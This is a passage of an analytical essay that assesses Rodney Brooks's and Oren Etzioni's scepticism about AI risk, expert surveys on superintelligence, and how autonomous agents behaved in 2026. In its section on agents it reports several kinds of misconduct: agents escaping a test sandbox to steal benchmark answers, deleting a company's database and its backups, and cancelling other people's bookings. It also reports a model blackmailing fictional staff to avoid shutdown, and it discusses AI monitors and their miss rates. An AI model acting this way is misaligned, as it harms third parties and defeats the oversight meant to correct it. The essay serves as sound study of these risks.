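Three years later, in a long essay on seven common errors in predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) now treated machines with the wrong values and machines that hate people as separate fears. He accepted a mild version of the first. After he bought an airline ticket, websites kept showing him ads for flights to the same city, and he blamed a badly designed scoring rule. But he saw this as a sign of stupid software rather than powerful software. He thought the paperclip maker was impossible, because a program clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the trouble it was causing.

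That doesn't answer Bostrom, whose machine may understand the trouble perfectly well. The cleaning robot could calculate the value column in the table exactly and still choose the last row, because nobody told it to maximise that column. Brooks's argument would have been stronger if he had said that engineers will use a machine's understanding of people to set its goals. A robot that works out what its owner meant by "clean the house", and aims at that, would choose 5 and 5. Brooks came close to saying this, but engineers would still have to make it work.

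He also argued that dangerous machines would not take anyone by surprise. Long before an evil superintelligence there would be less intelligent but belligerent machines, and before those "the really grumpy machines", and people would adapt along the way. Bostrom expected the last stage to go too quickly for people to adapt. Brooks cited what he had seen in factories as evidence against such rapid change. Brand-new plants still ran on controllers that imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s, and one large manufacturer of this equipment told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. He thought a program could hardly seize the world's factories while people had to rewire them by hand, and he called the paperclip story a "nutty fantasy". His argument is good for factories but much weaker for software that runs in data centres, and Brooks himself noted in the same essay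 that companies can release new code at almost no cost.

Brooks used the iPod as his example against extrapolation. In 2003, about $400 bought one with 10 gigabytes of storage, and that amount doubled every year to reach 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth had stopped once people could carry all their music. Brooks was right that trends can end abruptly, but this one ended because buyers had enough storage, and there is little sign that demand for intelligence has been met.

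Brooks also dismissed research on the problem. He called it a vain hope to prove mathematically that an AI system shares human goals, since large teams could not even prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers. He added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. However, horses are stronger than their riders but not cleverer, and Bostrom was worried about machines that are cleverer.

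These exchanges reflected a disagreement about the burden of proof. Brooks complained that when he questioned the danger of AGI, people told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be. He compared this with showing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton could not know its limits, and might suppose that it could run for ever or turn lead into gold. Brooks wrote that claims about a technology nobody knows how to build are equally impossible to refute. When a reader raised global warming, he replied that climate scientists had data, whereas there was no evidence that superintelligent machines were even possible. Russell thought a convincing argument was enough to justify concern. His standard seems more sensible for this kind of danger, because evidence of a superintelligence may not appear until one exists, but Brooks was right that it gives nobody a way to tell when to stop worrying.

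### Performance and competence

Brooks (2015) answered Edge's annual question, about machines that think, with *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. He argued that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it can do everything else a person with that skill could do. His example was chess. A laptop could beat any human champion, but it couldn't explain why one move was better than another, except that it left the opponent with fewer good options, and it could teach only by being a sparring partner.

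His other example was a network that correctly described a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. It could estimate the probability that each pixel belonged to the baby, but it didn't recognize that pixels at opposite edges of the picture couldn't both belong to the baby. A grotesque collage of eyes and feet might fool it, and it couldn't tell a robot where to hold the baby's bottle. Brooks wrote that concluding from such results that AI might run out of control was like seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drives. He called the fears "not even remotely well grounded".

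In 2017 Brooks used the distinction to make claims that anyone can now check. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, whether it is edible and whether a three-month-old can play. Brooks said that image-labelling systems had "no chance" of answering such questions. He also said that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course.

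Both descriptions were accurate in 2017 but are now badly out of date. Current models answer questions about photographs with ease and work on programs far longer than a page. The 2014 claim that deep learning would do little to help a machine draw implications or reason about what would happen if a fact were false is also out of date, although a model's account of how it reached an answer is still not always reliable. Brooks was right that the picture-labelling systems of the time would not automatically be good at anything else. But he took their narrowness as evidence that general ability was very far off, and for language and everyday knowledge it took less than ten years.

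Brooks might have been more careful, because he knew that many researchers had wrongly dismissed backpropagation, the learning method behind deep learning. In his 2015 essay he recalled that they had been sure it had no future. "They were wrong," he wrote. In 2017 he quoted Arthur C. Clarke's rule that an elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and admitted that he should perhaps be wary of it himself.

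### His own scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, and he has graded them in public every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had "held up pretty well" and had been, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

Brooks grades his predictions about language generously. He had predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and he counts LLMs as a success, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. But LLMs are themselves deep networks, as he explains in the same post, so they are hardly beyond deep learning. He had also expected a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025. He now calls that too optimistic because an LLM remembers only the text in its current input. Several chatbots do save notes about a user from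 one conversation to the next, though the network itself doesn't go on learning as a person would.

Brooks still holds that an LLM produces something that sounds like an answer rather than an actual answer. When he asked ChatGPT for help with a program for Apple's M1 chips, it gave him detailed instructions for using functions that did not exist. His complaint was fair for an early version, but it explains too little as a general account of LLMs. Code that only sounded right would fail when run, and he concedes that coding assistants have made "real progress".

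Robots have developed much more as he expected. In the summer he updated the list in Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| What Brooks predicted | Earliest date he gave in 2018 | His view by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home | 2026 | No demonstration yet |
| Robots in use that carry a parcel from the van into the house | 2028 | Will take much longer |
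| Robot that helps old people wash, get out of bed and use the toilet | 2028 | Will take much longer |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Still open; progress very slow |
| AI with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse | 2030 | Still open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Still open |

These forecasts are that something will *not* happen before a certain year, which is easier to get right than a forecast that it will, and Brooks scores them himself. But others in the field broadly agree with him about robots. He quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which executives of humanoid robot companies tried to lower expectations. According to a November 2026 notice on Robohub, the new report of AI100, the Stanford study that Horvitz began, lists embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, among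 the great open challenges. Brooks blames the slow progress on training methods that treat a robot like a character in a video game and ignore the forces on its body. He thinks the main improvement has been in suction cups, which can now pick packages out of a jumbled pile better than any robot hand with fingers.

Brooks's prediction about lizard-level intentionality is harder to judge, because he never said how he would recognise it. Software agents now work toward an assigned goal through long series of steps, which looks somewhat like intention. Whether they have goals in any deeper sense is better considered alongside Etzioni's claim that intelligence doesn't bring autonomy.

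This uneven record weakens his original argument more than an even one would have. He had said that a dangerous AI would need to understand the world, understand people, and have dexterous hands "and/or other tools". Robotic hands have barely advanced, but a machine that can converse, persuade and write software has other tools, and it needs hands much less than a robot without those abilities does.

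### Denial first, reliability later

In 2014 Brooks denied that AI was a threat, and he did not redirect concern to the reliability of existing systems. He mentioned that a Roomba has three separate ways of detecting a staircase and that Baxter backs away from people, but only to show how little other knowledge the two robots had. He called for no safety research and said worrying about evil AI was an "immense waste of time". In 2017 he praised Etzioni for proposing sensible rules on how people use AI, but did not pursue the subject further.

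Brooks often discusses reliability problems in his recent writing. In March 2025 he predicted that the next decade's contest over LLMs would be about the mechanisms that keep them "boxed in", most of which nobody had yet invented. He thinks walking humanoid robots are unsafe near people. Factory robots must have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on whoever pressed the button. Rethink had solved a similar problem in its Baxter robot with a circuit that used current from the unpowered motors to brake the arms so they could not drop suddenly on someone underneath.

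Brooks also examined Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm the decision. They came to more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stopped taxis blocked junctions.

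Dietterich and Horvitz would recognise these as near-term reliability problems. Brooks raises them mainly to counter companies' inflated promises about their products, not as an alternative to Bostrom's concern. He wants LLMs constrained because they make things up, not because they might resist correction.

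## Was Etzioni right that intelligence does not bring autonomy?

Brooks thought a machine with a will of its own was centuries away. Oren Etzioni instead argued, in his December 2014 essay *AI Won't Exterminate Us*, that making software more intelligent doesn't give it a will at all. He was probably right about that. But a machine can do great harm while pursuing goals that people gave it, and since 2014 people have given AI systems much more freedom to pursue those goals.

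### The calculator argument

The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* quotes the essay's main passages. The argument in them runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI system could turn on humanity only if it formed goals of its own and acted on them.
2. Intelligence alone does not supply such goals.
3. So software does not become a threat of this kind by becoming more intelligent.

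Etzioni wrote that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He said that expecting AI to act for its own purposes "is like saying a calculator will start making its own ...". He attributed the confusion to people's fear of becoming irrelevant and warned that frightened people might hold back research that could save lives.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni (2017) treated intelligence and autonomy as separate qualities. Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night, he said, have plenty of autonomy but not much intelligence. AlphaGo was the reverse, since it could beat the best Go players but was free only to choose its next move and couldn't even decide to play another game. Etzioni thought his seven-year-old son was more autonomous than any AI system. A year earlier, according to GeekWire, he had called AlphaGo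 "nothing more than a fancy calculator" that didn't even know it had won.

In the lecture, Etzioni described intelligence and autonomy as "orthogonal", a word Bostrom also used. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine doesn't acquire a wish to rule just by becoming more intelligent, so Bostrom could have accepted Etzioni's claim that intelligence supplies no goals. But Bostrom thought a machine could be dangerous without choosing its own goals, like the paperclip maker in his example.

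Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, gave this reply in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, also in December 2014. He wrote that advanced AI probably wouldn't "wake up" or be malicious, but would make and carry out plans for whatever goal it had, perhaps winning an election. Harm to people would be a side effect of its using every available resource. He added that this alone didn't prove the danger was serious, since the safety problem might look easier after a few more decades of research.

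### Two meanings of autonomy

Part of the disagreement came from the word "autonomy", which can mean either of two abilities that a calculator lacks. A system may form its own final goals, as a person might decide to take up painting, or it may act for long stretches on goals that somebody else set, as a courier does.

| Meaning of autonomy | Does a machine need it to do great harm? | Does intelligence bring it? |
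|---|---|---|
| Forming its own final goals | No, an assigned goal can be enough | Probably not by itself |
| Acting for long stretches on assigned goals | Usually | Not by itself, but it makes this kind of autonomy easy to add and worth paying for |

Etzioni's conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing throughout, and neither meaning quite works.

If autonomy means forming final goals, Etzioni's own lecture contains an example of a system that does damage without it. He imagined telling a digital assistant to free some space on his hard drive, and the assistant deleting a dataset that had taken years to assemble, along with a funding proposal and all its copies. This updates the disk example from his 1994 paper with Weld.

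If autonomy instead means acting for long stretches, it's much more plausible that a dangerous machine needs it, and Etzioni agreed. He said that computer viruses aren't intelligent but are dangerous because they copy themselves from machine to machine. He said of weapons that can kill without a human decision, "The intelligence is not the problem. It's the autonomy." Neither a virus nor such a weapon picks its own final goal, so both examples fit this meaning of autonomy. His reassurance then depends on intelligent software staying under close direction, which depends on how hard it is to let the software act on its own and whether anybody wants to.

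### How a problem solver becomes an agent

Critics thought it would be very easy to turn a tool into an agent. In the thread *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one commenter wrote that a tool is just one "do { } while (condition)" loop away from being an agent. Such a loop repeats instructions for as long as a condition holds.

Take a program that receives a goal and a description of a situation, and names the best next action. It only gives advice. To make it act, a programmer needs four steps:

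1. Read the current state of the world.
2. Give the program that state and the goal, and ask for the best next action.
3. Carry out the action.
4. Check whether the goal has been reached. If it hasn't, go back to step 1.

Suppose the goal is a place in a full gym class. On the first pass, the program recommends joining the waiting list. On the second, the class is still full, so it recommends looking at how the website handles bookings. On the third, it finds that the site lets anyone cancel anyone's booking, so it recommends cancelling a stranger's. On the fourth, a place is free, and the loop books it and stops. The stranger has lost their place even though the program has no goals of its own and the loop is too simple to have any.

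*AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes a very similar real case, in which an agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

Some commenters in the LessWrong discussion disputed the argument. One objected that a general problem solver already has built-in patterns of behaviour, which might conflict with any goal that somebody adds later. Another thought Etzioni was right not to equate intelligence with autonomy, and that his critics needed a far more rigorous proof that the two occur together.

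The loop also does little if the program inside it is weak, as Etzioni knew from his softbots. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), a position paper, traces how software agents came to look like an imminent breakthrough in the 1990s. That breakthrough didn't follow. The first agents that programmers built from language models, in 2023, often got stuck repeating themselves because they weren't competent at the second step. Once models improved, the same simple loop could do much more. So intelligence didn't by itself produce autonomy, in the sense of acting for long stretches, but autonomy of that kind required it.

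### The science tests

Etzioni's other reason for calm was that AI was still weak. In the 2014 essay he wrote that no program could pass a science test for fourth-graders, who are about nine or ten, and that much of what an average child finds easy would stay extremely difficult for software "for many years to come". He was well placed to know, because his institute was starting work on Aristo, a program for answering school science questions, and the first version scored well below 50 per cent on fourth-grade multiple-choice tests.

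The institute then offered a $50,000 prize for software that could take an eighth-grade test, for pupils aged about 13 or 14. Etzioni said in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* (2016) that more than 780 teams worked on it for several months and none scored above 60 per cent. Guessing would have scored about 25 per cent. The best programs relied on which words tend to appear together. Asked whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducts electricity best, a program could choose the bat because documents often mention iron and electricity together. Etzioni called these educated guesses, and added that no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a ten-year-old can.

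Three years later, Aristo, a system from his own institute, passed the test. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that it answered 91.6 per cent of the eighth-grade questions correctly and over 83 per cent of those for twelfth grade, the last year of high school. Aristo combined eight solvers. Some searched for the answer in a large body of text and others reasoned over simple facts, but most of the success came from two solvers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

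The team checked whether the score was misleading. On eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which didn't exist when the project began, Aristo averaged 93.3 per cent. A version that saw the answer options without the questions got only 38 per cent across all the tests. When the researchers doubled the options from four to eight, choosing the extra ones to fool Aristo, its score fell by about 10 per cent. However, they left out every question that had a diagram or needed a written answer, which left only about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Clark and his co-authors also said that Aristo probably didn't reach its answers the way a person would.

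Etzioni described the software of 2014 accurately, but deep learning overtook his marker in less than five years. He had written about deep learning in Wired three years before Aristo's success. The University of Washington's *Oren Etzioni in Wired* (2016) quotes the article's headline, that deep learning "isn't a dangerous magic genie. It's just math". BERT and its successors are indeed just mathematics, but that fact turned out to be of very little help in judging what they could do.

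### The canaries

By 2020 Etzioni had tired of arguing about dates and proposed a test instead. In an article for MIT Technology Review, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, he named several achievements that would be early warnings of human-level AI. He explained in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020) that if they happened, AI was a lot closer than people had thought, and if they didn't, the danger was still hypothetical and "Decades, maybe even centuries out". This improved on Brooks's essay, which had given a number of years but no way to test it.

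The canary Etzioni found most interesting was a program that formulates its own learning problems. He said that machines learn the way baby penguins fish: the parents catch the fish, chew it and spoon-feed it to the chicks. People decide what a program should learn, label the examples and write the *loss function*, the formula that scores its mistakes, and the machine only finds the statistical pattern at the end. Current models can also do the earlier steps. If someone asks an AI agent for a filter that catches abusive messages, it can define the categories, label examples, choose a loss function, and train and test the filter. A person usually still decides that the filter is worth having, so Etzioni could say that this canary has not quite fallen.

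Self-driving cars have reached a similar level of autonomy. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen. When San Francisco's traffic lights went out, Waymo's cars sent requests for help to remote staff.

The evidence on AI doctors is stronger. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system reached the right diagnosis 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. The warning sign has therefore appeared for diagnosis, but the study didn't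 test whether the system could examine people, persuade them to take their pills or answer for mistakes, as a doctor must.

Language models have also passed the limited Turing tests that Etzioni proposed as warning signs. In a full Turing test, a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Etzioni thought this was useless as a warning, because a program that truly passed would already have human-level intelligence. He proposed narrower tests such as *Winograd schemas*, which ask what a pronoun refers to. If a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too small, what is too small? The answer takes some knowledge of trophies and suitcases. GPT-2, a model from 2019, got about 71 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for earlier language models and roughly 92 per cent for people. Later models closed the gap. Etzioni told Stanford that he would begin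 any serious Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and that he wouldn't rely on GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, to take it. Today's models do very well on the SAT.

By Etzioni's own test, then, human-level AI is much closer than he believed in 2020. He had also expected that once the canaries began to fall, there would be ample time to design off switches and decide what AI must never do. A LessWrong post, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence..."*, objected that if human-level AI is near when the canaries fall, and the safety work takes many years, people have to start before then. The post, written in the first months of Covid-19, compared Etzioni's plan to withholding money from disease control until an epidemic is spreading. The objection looks even stronger now that several canaries have fallen within about six years. But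 the critic also underestimated progress, having doubted that a program would formulate its own learning problems within ten years.

### What agents do unattended in 2026

For most of the history of chatbots, a person typed a request and the program answered it. Later models could work for hours, but a person still chose the task. Mollick (2026) wrote in *Agency and Agents* that this "is no longer always true." His main evidence was a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

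OpenAI had been testing how well an unreleased model could hack. For such tests, companies remove the safeguards that the public versions have and confine each copy of the model to a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection. The model got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, according to Schneier and Raghavan. PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reported that hundreds of agents took part and that nobody had told them to attack another company. Anthropic disclosed break-ins during its own tests that month. In August the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that agents in its tests had invented online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies, according to Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

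None of this requires a machine with final goals of its own, so Etzioni's calculator argument holds on that point. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, explained in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their makers have trained them not to.

The episode counts much more heavily against his separation of intelligence from autonomy. OpenAI had set limits on the agents' freedom, and the agents got past them by hacking. In this case intelligence did bring autonomy, in the sense of freedom to act, without anyone granting it. The testers had removed the safeguards and asked for hacking, so the episode doesn't show how a commercial product behaves in ordinary use. But in April 2026 a commercial agent ran into a problem during a routine task at a company, tried to solve it, and deleted the company's database and all its backups.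 Etzioni and Weld had imagined almost the same accident in 1994.

Most people have not yet handed much over to agents. Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, cites a review by the research firm Gartner in which fewer than one in ten business deployments gave a "robust" return. Of 320 million Uber trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, agents arranged 500 food deliveries and four rides. This gives Etzioni some support, since it shows that autonomy still depends largely on people's choices. But companies are investing for much wider use, and Olson estimates that use of agents would have to grow by 2,000 to 3,000 per cent to justify their spending on data centres.

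### From AI guardians to circuit breakers

Etzioni has always wanted safeguards. In the 2016 interview he put existential risk "decades away if not centuries away", but he also proposed *AI guardians*, programs that monitor other AI programs. His example was a bank that uses software to approve loans. The software may discriminate by race even if it is never given an applicant's race, because it can learn to use postcodes as a substitute. A person would find this very hard to detect in a system with so many variables. A guardian could, for instance, submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode, compare the decisions, and repeat the test as the software changed.

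Etzioni admitted that guardians were "very much a vision at this point". The University of Washington's list of his writings shows that he continued to promote the idea, publishing *To Keep AI Safe – Use AI* in 2016 and calling for automatic audits of high-stakes decisions in 2019. AI companies now routinely use some models to monitor others.

A guardian helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the system it monitors. Suppose agents carry out 5 million tasks a day and break a rule in one task in 1,000, which makes 5,000 violations a day. If the guardian misses one violation in 100, 50 get past it each day. But if the guardian is a similar model with similar training, it may overlook what the agents overlooked. If it misses half the violations, 2,500 get past it each day.

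In August 2026 Etzioni used similar arithmetic in GeekWire to argue against relying on alignment, which means training a model to have the right aims. A model that behaves well 99.9 per cent of the time will still commit thousands of violations a day across millions of tasks. He noted that Anthropic's Claude, when told in a test that it faced shutdown, had blackmailed fictional employees. The example is striking because avoiding shutdown is one of Bostrom's instrumental goals, and the 2014 essay had treated talk of AI acting for its own purposes as a confusion. He also pointed out that alignment does not stop people from stripping the safety training out of a model. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* he worried about people using thousands of agents to flood even school board elections with fake media.

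Etzioni now proposes *bounded autonomy*, which means limiting what an agent can do, whatever its goals. He wrote that people put a breaker on every circuit instead of trying to align electricity, and that a breaker works whatever caused the surge. Similarly, an agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. Unlike a guardian, such a limit requires no judgment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also compare AI with electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they oppose treating AI as a separate and highly autonomous species.

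The comparison is imperfect because electricity doesn't look for a way around the breaker, whereas OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox. In *Murphy's Law of AI*, Etzioni called that summer's break-ins entirely predictable and concluded that people should restrict agents more tightly. This is probably good advice for the agents of 2026, but it becomes harder to follow as agents get better at finding flaws in software, including the software that confines them.

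Etzioni returned to the subject on 11 October 2026, after a filmed debate with Max Tegmark, one of Hawking's co-authors in 2014. In *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*, Etzioni (2026) wrote that they agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. They disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error caused the OpenAI breakout. The companies had divided in the same way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed rogue agents, while Anthropic blamed a mistake involving an outside partner. Both explanations can be true, since somebody built a sandbox with a hole in it and the agents were capable enough to find it.

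## What did Etzioni's poll of AI experts show?

The poll showed that most senior AI researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Etzioni offered this as evidence that they didn't see superintelligence as a threat, but he hadn't asked them about threats. In surveys that included questions about threats, most researchers expected advanced AI to do more good than harm, and many also put the chance of disaster at 5 or 10 per cent.

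### One question to 193 people

In March 2016 AAAI sent its fellows an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf. The society honours fellows for contributions that usually span at least ten years, so most were well into their careers. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 fellows (41 per cent) replied.

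| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

None of the fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and that prediction was correct. When the ten years ended in March 2026, AI systems had overtaken people at many kinds of intellectual work, but none met the poll's definition, which covers practically every field, including wisdom and social skills. The six fellows in the second row expected superintelligence in 10 to 25 years, a period that ends in 2041.

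The answers were crude, because "more than 25 years" could mean 30 years or 500. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, wrote that many fellows would have picked "several centuries" if they could. The poll also didn't let fellows express uncertainty. If all 80 had seen a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years, each would sensibly have ticked a later answer, since that was more likely, and the poll would have reported that nobody expected superintelligence by 2041. The poll could not have detected that 30 per cent chance, which is high for something that might end human control of the planet.

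### From a date to a headline

Etzioni published the results that September in an MIT Technology Review article, which Woord's *The Era of AI* reprints. He added the last two rows together and wrote that for 92.5 per cent of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", a phrase that did not appear in the question. Twenty-five years is not very far off by ordinary standards, since a student who finished a doctorate in 2016 would probably still be working in 2041. The article's headline, "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", made a stronger claim.

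The article was more careful than its headline. Etzioni listed the potential risk of superintelligence among several "valid concerns" about AI, and he concluded only that the data did not support predictions that it would arrive in the foreseeable future. He warned that survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded and who is asked. He also told Carmichael that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. So he objected mainly to the urgency of the warnings.

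Etzioni quoted fellows' comments to support his reading. One wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump. Etzioni also named four of the 44 fellows who chose to identify themselves in the anonymous survey: Brooks, the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, and Peter Norvig of Google, who co-wrote the AI textbook with Russell.

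### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Russell had also answered the poll. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied to the article in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years", so by Etzioni's reasoning he was one of the experts who saw no danger, although he had been warning about it in public for more than two years.

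Bostrom would have been in the same group, since he thought the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates. He was not unusual among people who worried about AI. Muehlhauser and his co-author wrote in a 2014 World Economic Forum article that they both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start early because they thought it would take several decades, and on that view 25 years is not much time.

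Dafoe and Russell joked that Etzioni could just as well have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", since three-quarters of the fellows had given a date of some kind. They also answered his complaint that gloomy predictions ignore the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They wrote that a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns is not forgetting that power stations produce cheap electricity.

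They were right about the missing question, which is a serious flaw, but they went slightly too far in calling the poll "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's survey. A quarter of Etzioni's fellows answered "never", whereas only 7 of 170 people in Bostrom's survey said the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50 per cent. Some people may think human-level AI is possible and superintelligence isn't, which would explain part of the gap, but Etzioni's fellows still look more sceptical. They were not neutral either. Dafoe was a research associate of Bostrom's centre, the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute announced the reply on its website and said a more detailed analysis had found the two surveys' results similar.

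Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016, and the magazine printed his response below theirs. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said he had also apologised to Bostrom by email, and that Bostrom had graciously accepted. He agreed that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied. He still maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data and that his article offered "unique data on this topic", but he did not say why a question about dates should count as data about risk.

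### The survey Etzioni wanted to replace

Etzioni had run his poll because he distrusted the one in Bostrom's book. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes that earlier survey in full. In 2012 and 2013 the two philosophers emailed a questionnaire to four groups. They asked each respondent to name the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that human-level AI existed, which they defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Asking for three dates let people express doubt as well as a best guess. The two also asked whether the long-run effect on humanity would be good or bad.

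| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
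| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The most cited researchers are the best match for Etzioni's fellows. They typically gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, and even odds that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. A person with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, because that period ended in 2041. The same researchers, on average, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent. Most of the fellows could therefore have expected superintelligence after 2041 and still thought it might destroy humanity.

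The survey has serious limits of its own. More than two-thirds of the replies, 115 of 170, came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The AGI enthusiasts were the most likely to reply, gave the earliest dates and saw the most danger, which shifted the overall figures towards their views. Anyone who belonged to more than one group counted once in each. The group that matters most here contained only 29 people. Dafoe and Russell wrote that more than half of the group saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome, which could be as few as 15 researchers.

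People who find the whole subject silly may also have ignored the email. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom tested for this by pressing 28 people who had not replied, but only three responded, far too few to tell. They wrote that they wanted to find out what experts believed, not to produce well-founded predictions.

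Etzioni had complained in particular that Bostrom relied on data from Greece. This complaint was misplaced, because the members of the Greek association gave the latest date for a 90 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence and the lowest chance of a bad outcome. Without them, the survey would have looked more alarming. Etzioni was right to want a sample of leading researchers, and he got 80 replies from them, compared with Müller and Bostrom's 29. His survey would have been valuable if he had asked the same questions as Müller and Bostrom.

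### Lists of names

Before the poll, people had mostly argued about expert opinion by naming experts. In early 2015 several articles claimed that real AI researchers weren't worried about superintelligence, and they tended to quote Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu and Yann LeCun of Facebook. The blogger Scott Alexander answered in May 2015 with his own list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex. He included only prominent professors or industry scientists in the field who had made several strong statements about superintelligence arriving soon or posing an extreme risk. He found ten living researchers, and added Turing and Good. The ten included Russell, McAllester from the 2009 panel, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the main textbook on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from trial and error.

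Alexander's list refuted the claim that no serious researcher was concerned and showed that opinion was divided, but it couldn't show how many researchers were on each side. In a field of 10,000, either side could list 100 names even if only 1 per cent of researchers agreed with it. The people on the list also disagreed with one another. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to displace humanity and welcomed them as our heirs.

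One of Alexander's readers raised a problem that also applies to surveys. People who are hopeful about life on Mars are probably more likely to become astrophysicists, so many astrophysicists believing in it proves little, and the same may be true of AI. Alexander replied that anyone who dismisses AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant has no one left to trust.

He worried that his list would suggest two hostile camps, when sceptics and believers both mostly wanted a few bright people to work on the problem, without panic or a ban on research. LeCun had said that precautions were worth designing even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off. Horvitz, whom journalists often cited as a sceptic, had told the American broadcaster NPR that the stakes were high enough to justify the effort "even if there was a low, small chance" of such scenarios. According to Slate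 Star Codex, the real disagreement was over whether people could safely wait until the danger was closer, or whether AI might then advance too fast for them. Etzioni and Russell illustrate this, since in 2016 neither expected superintelligence within 25 years, but they drew opposite conclusions about what to do in the meantime.

### Larger surveys

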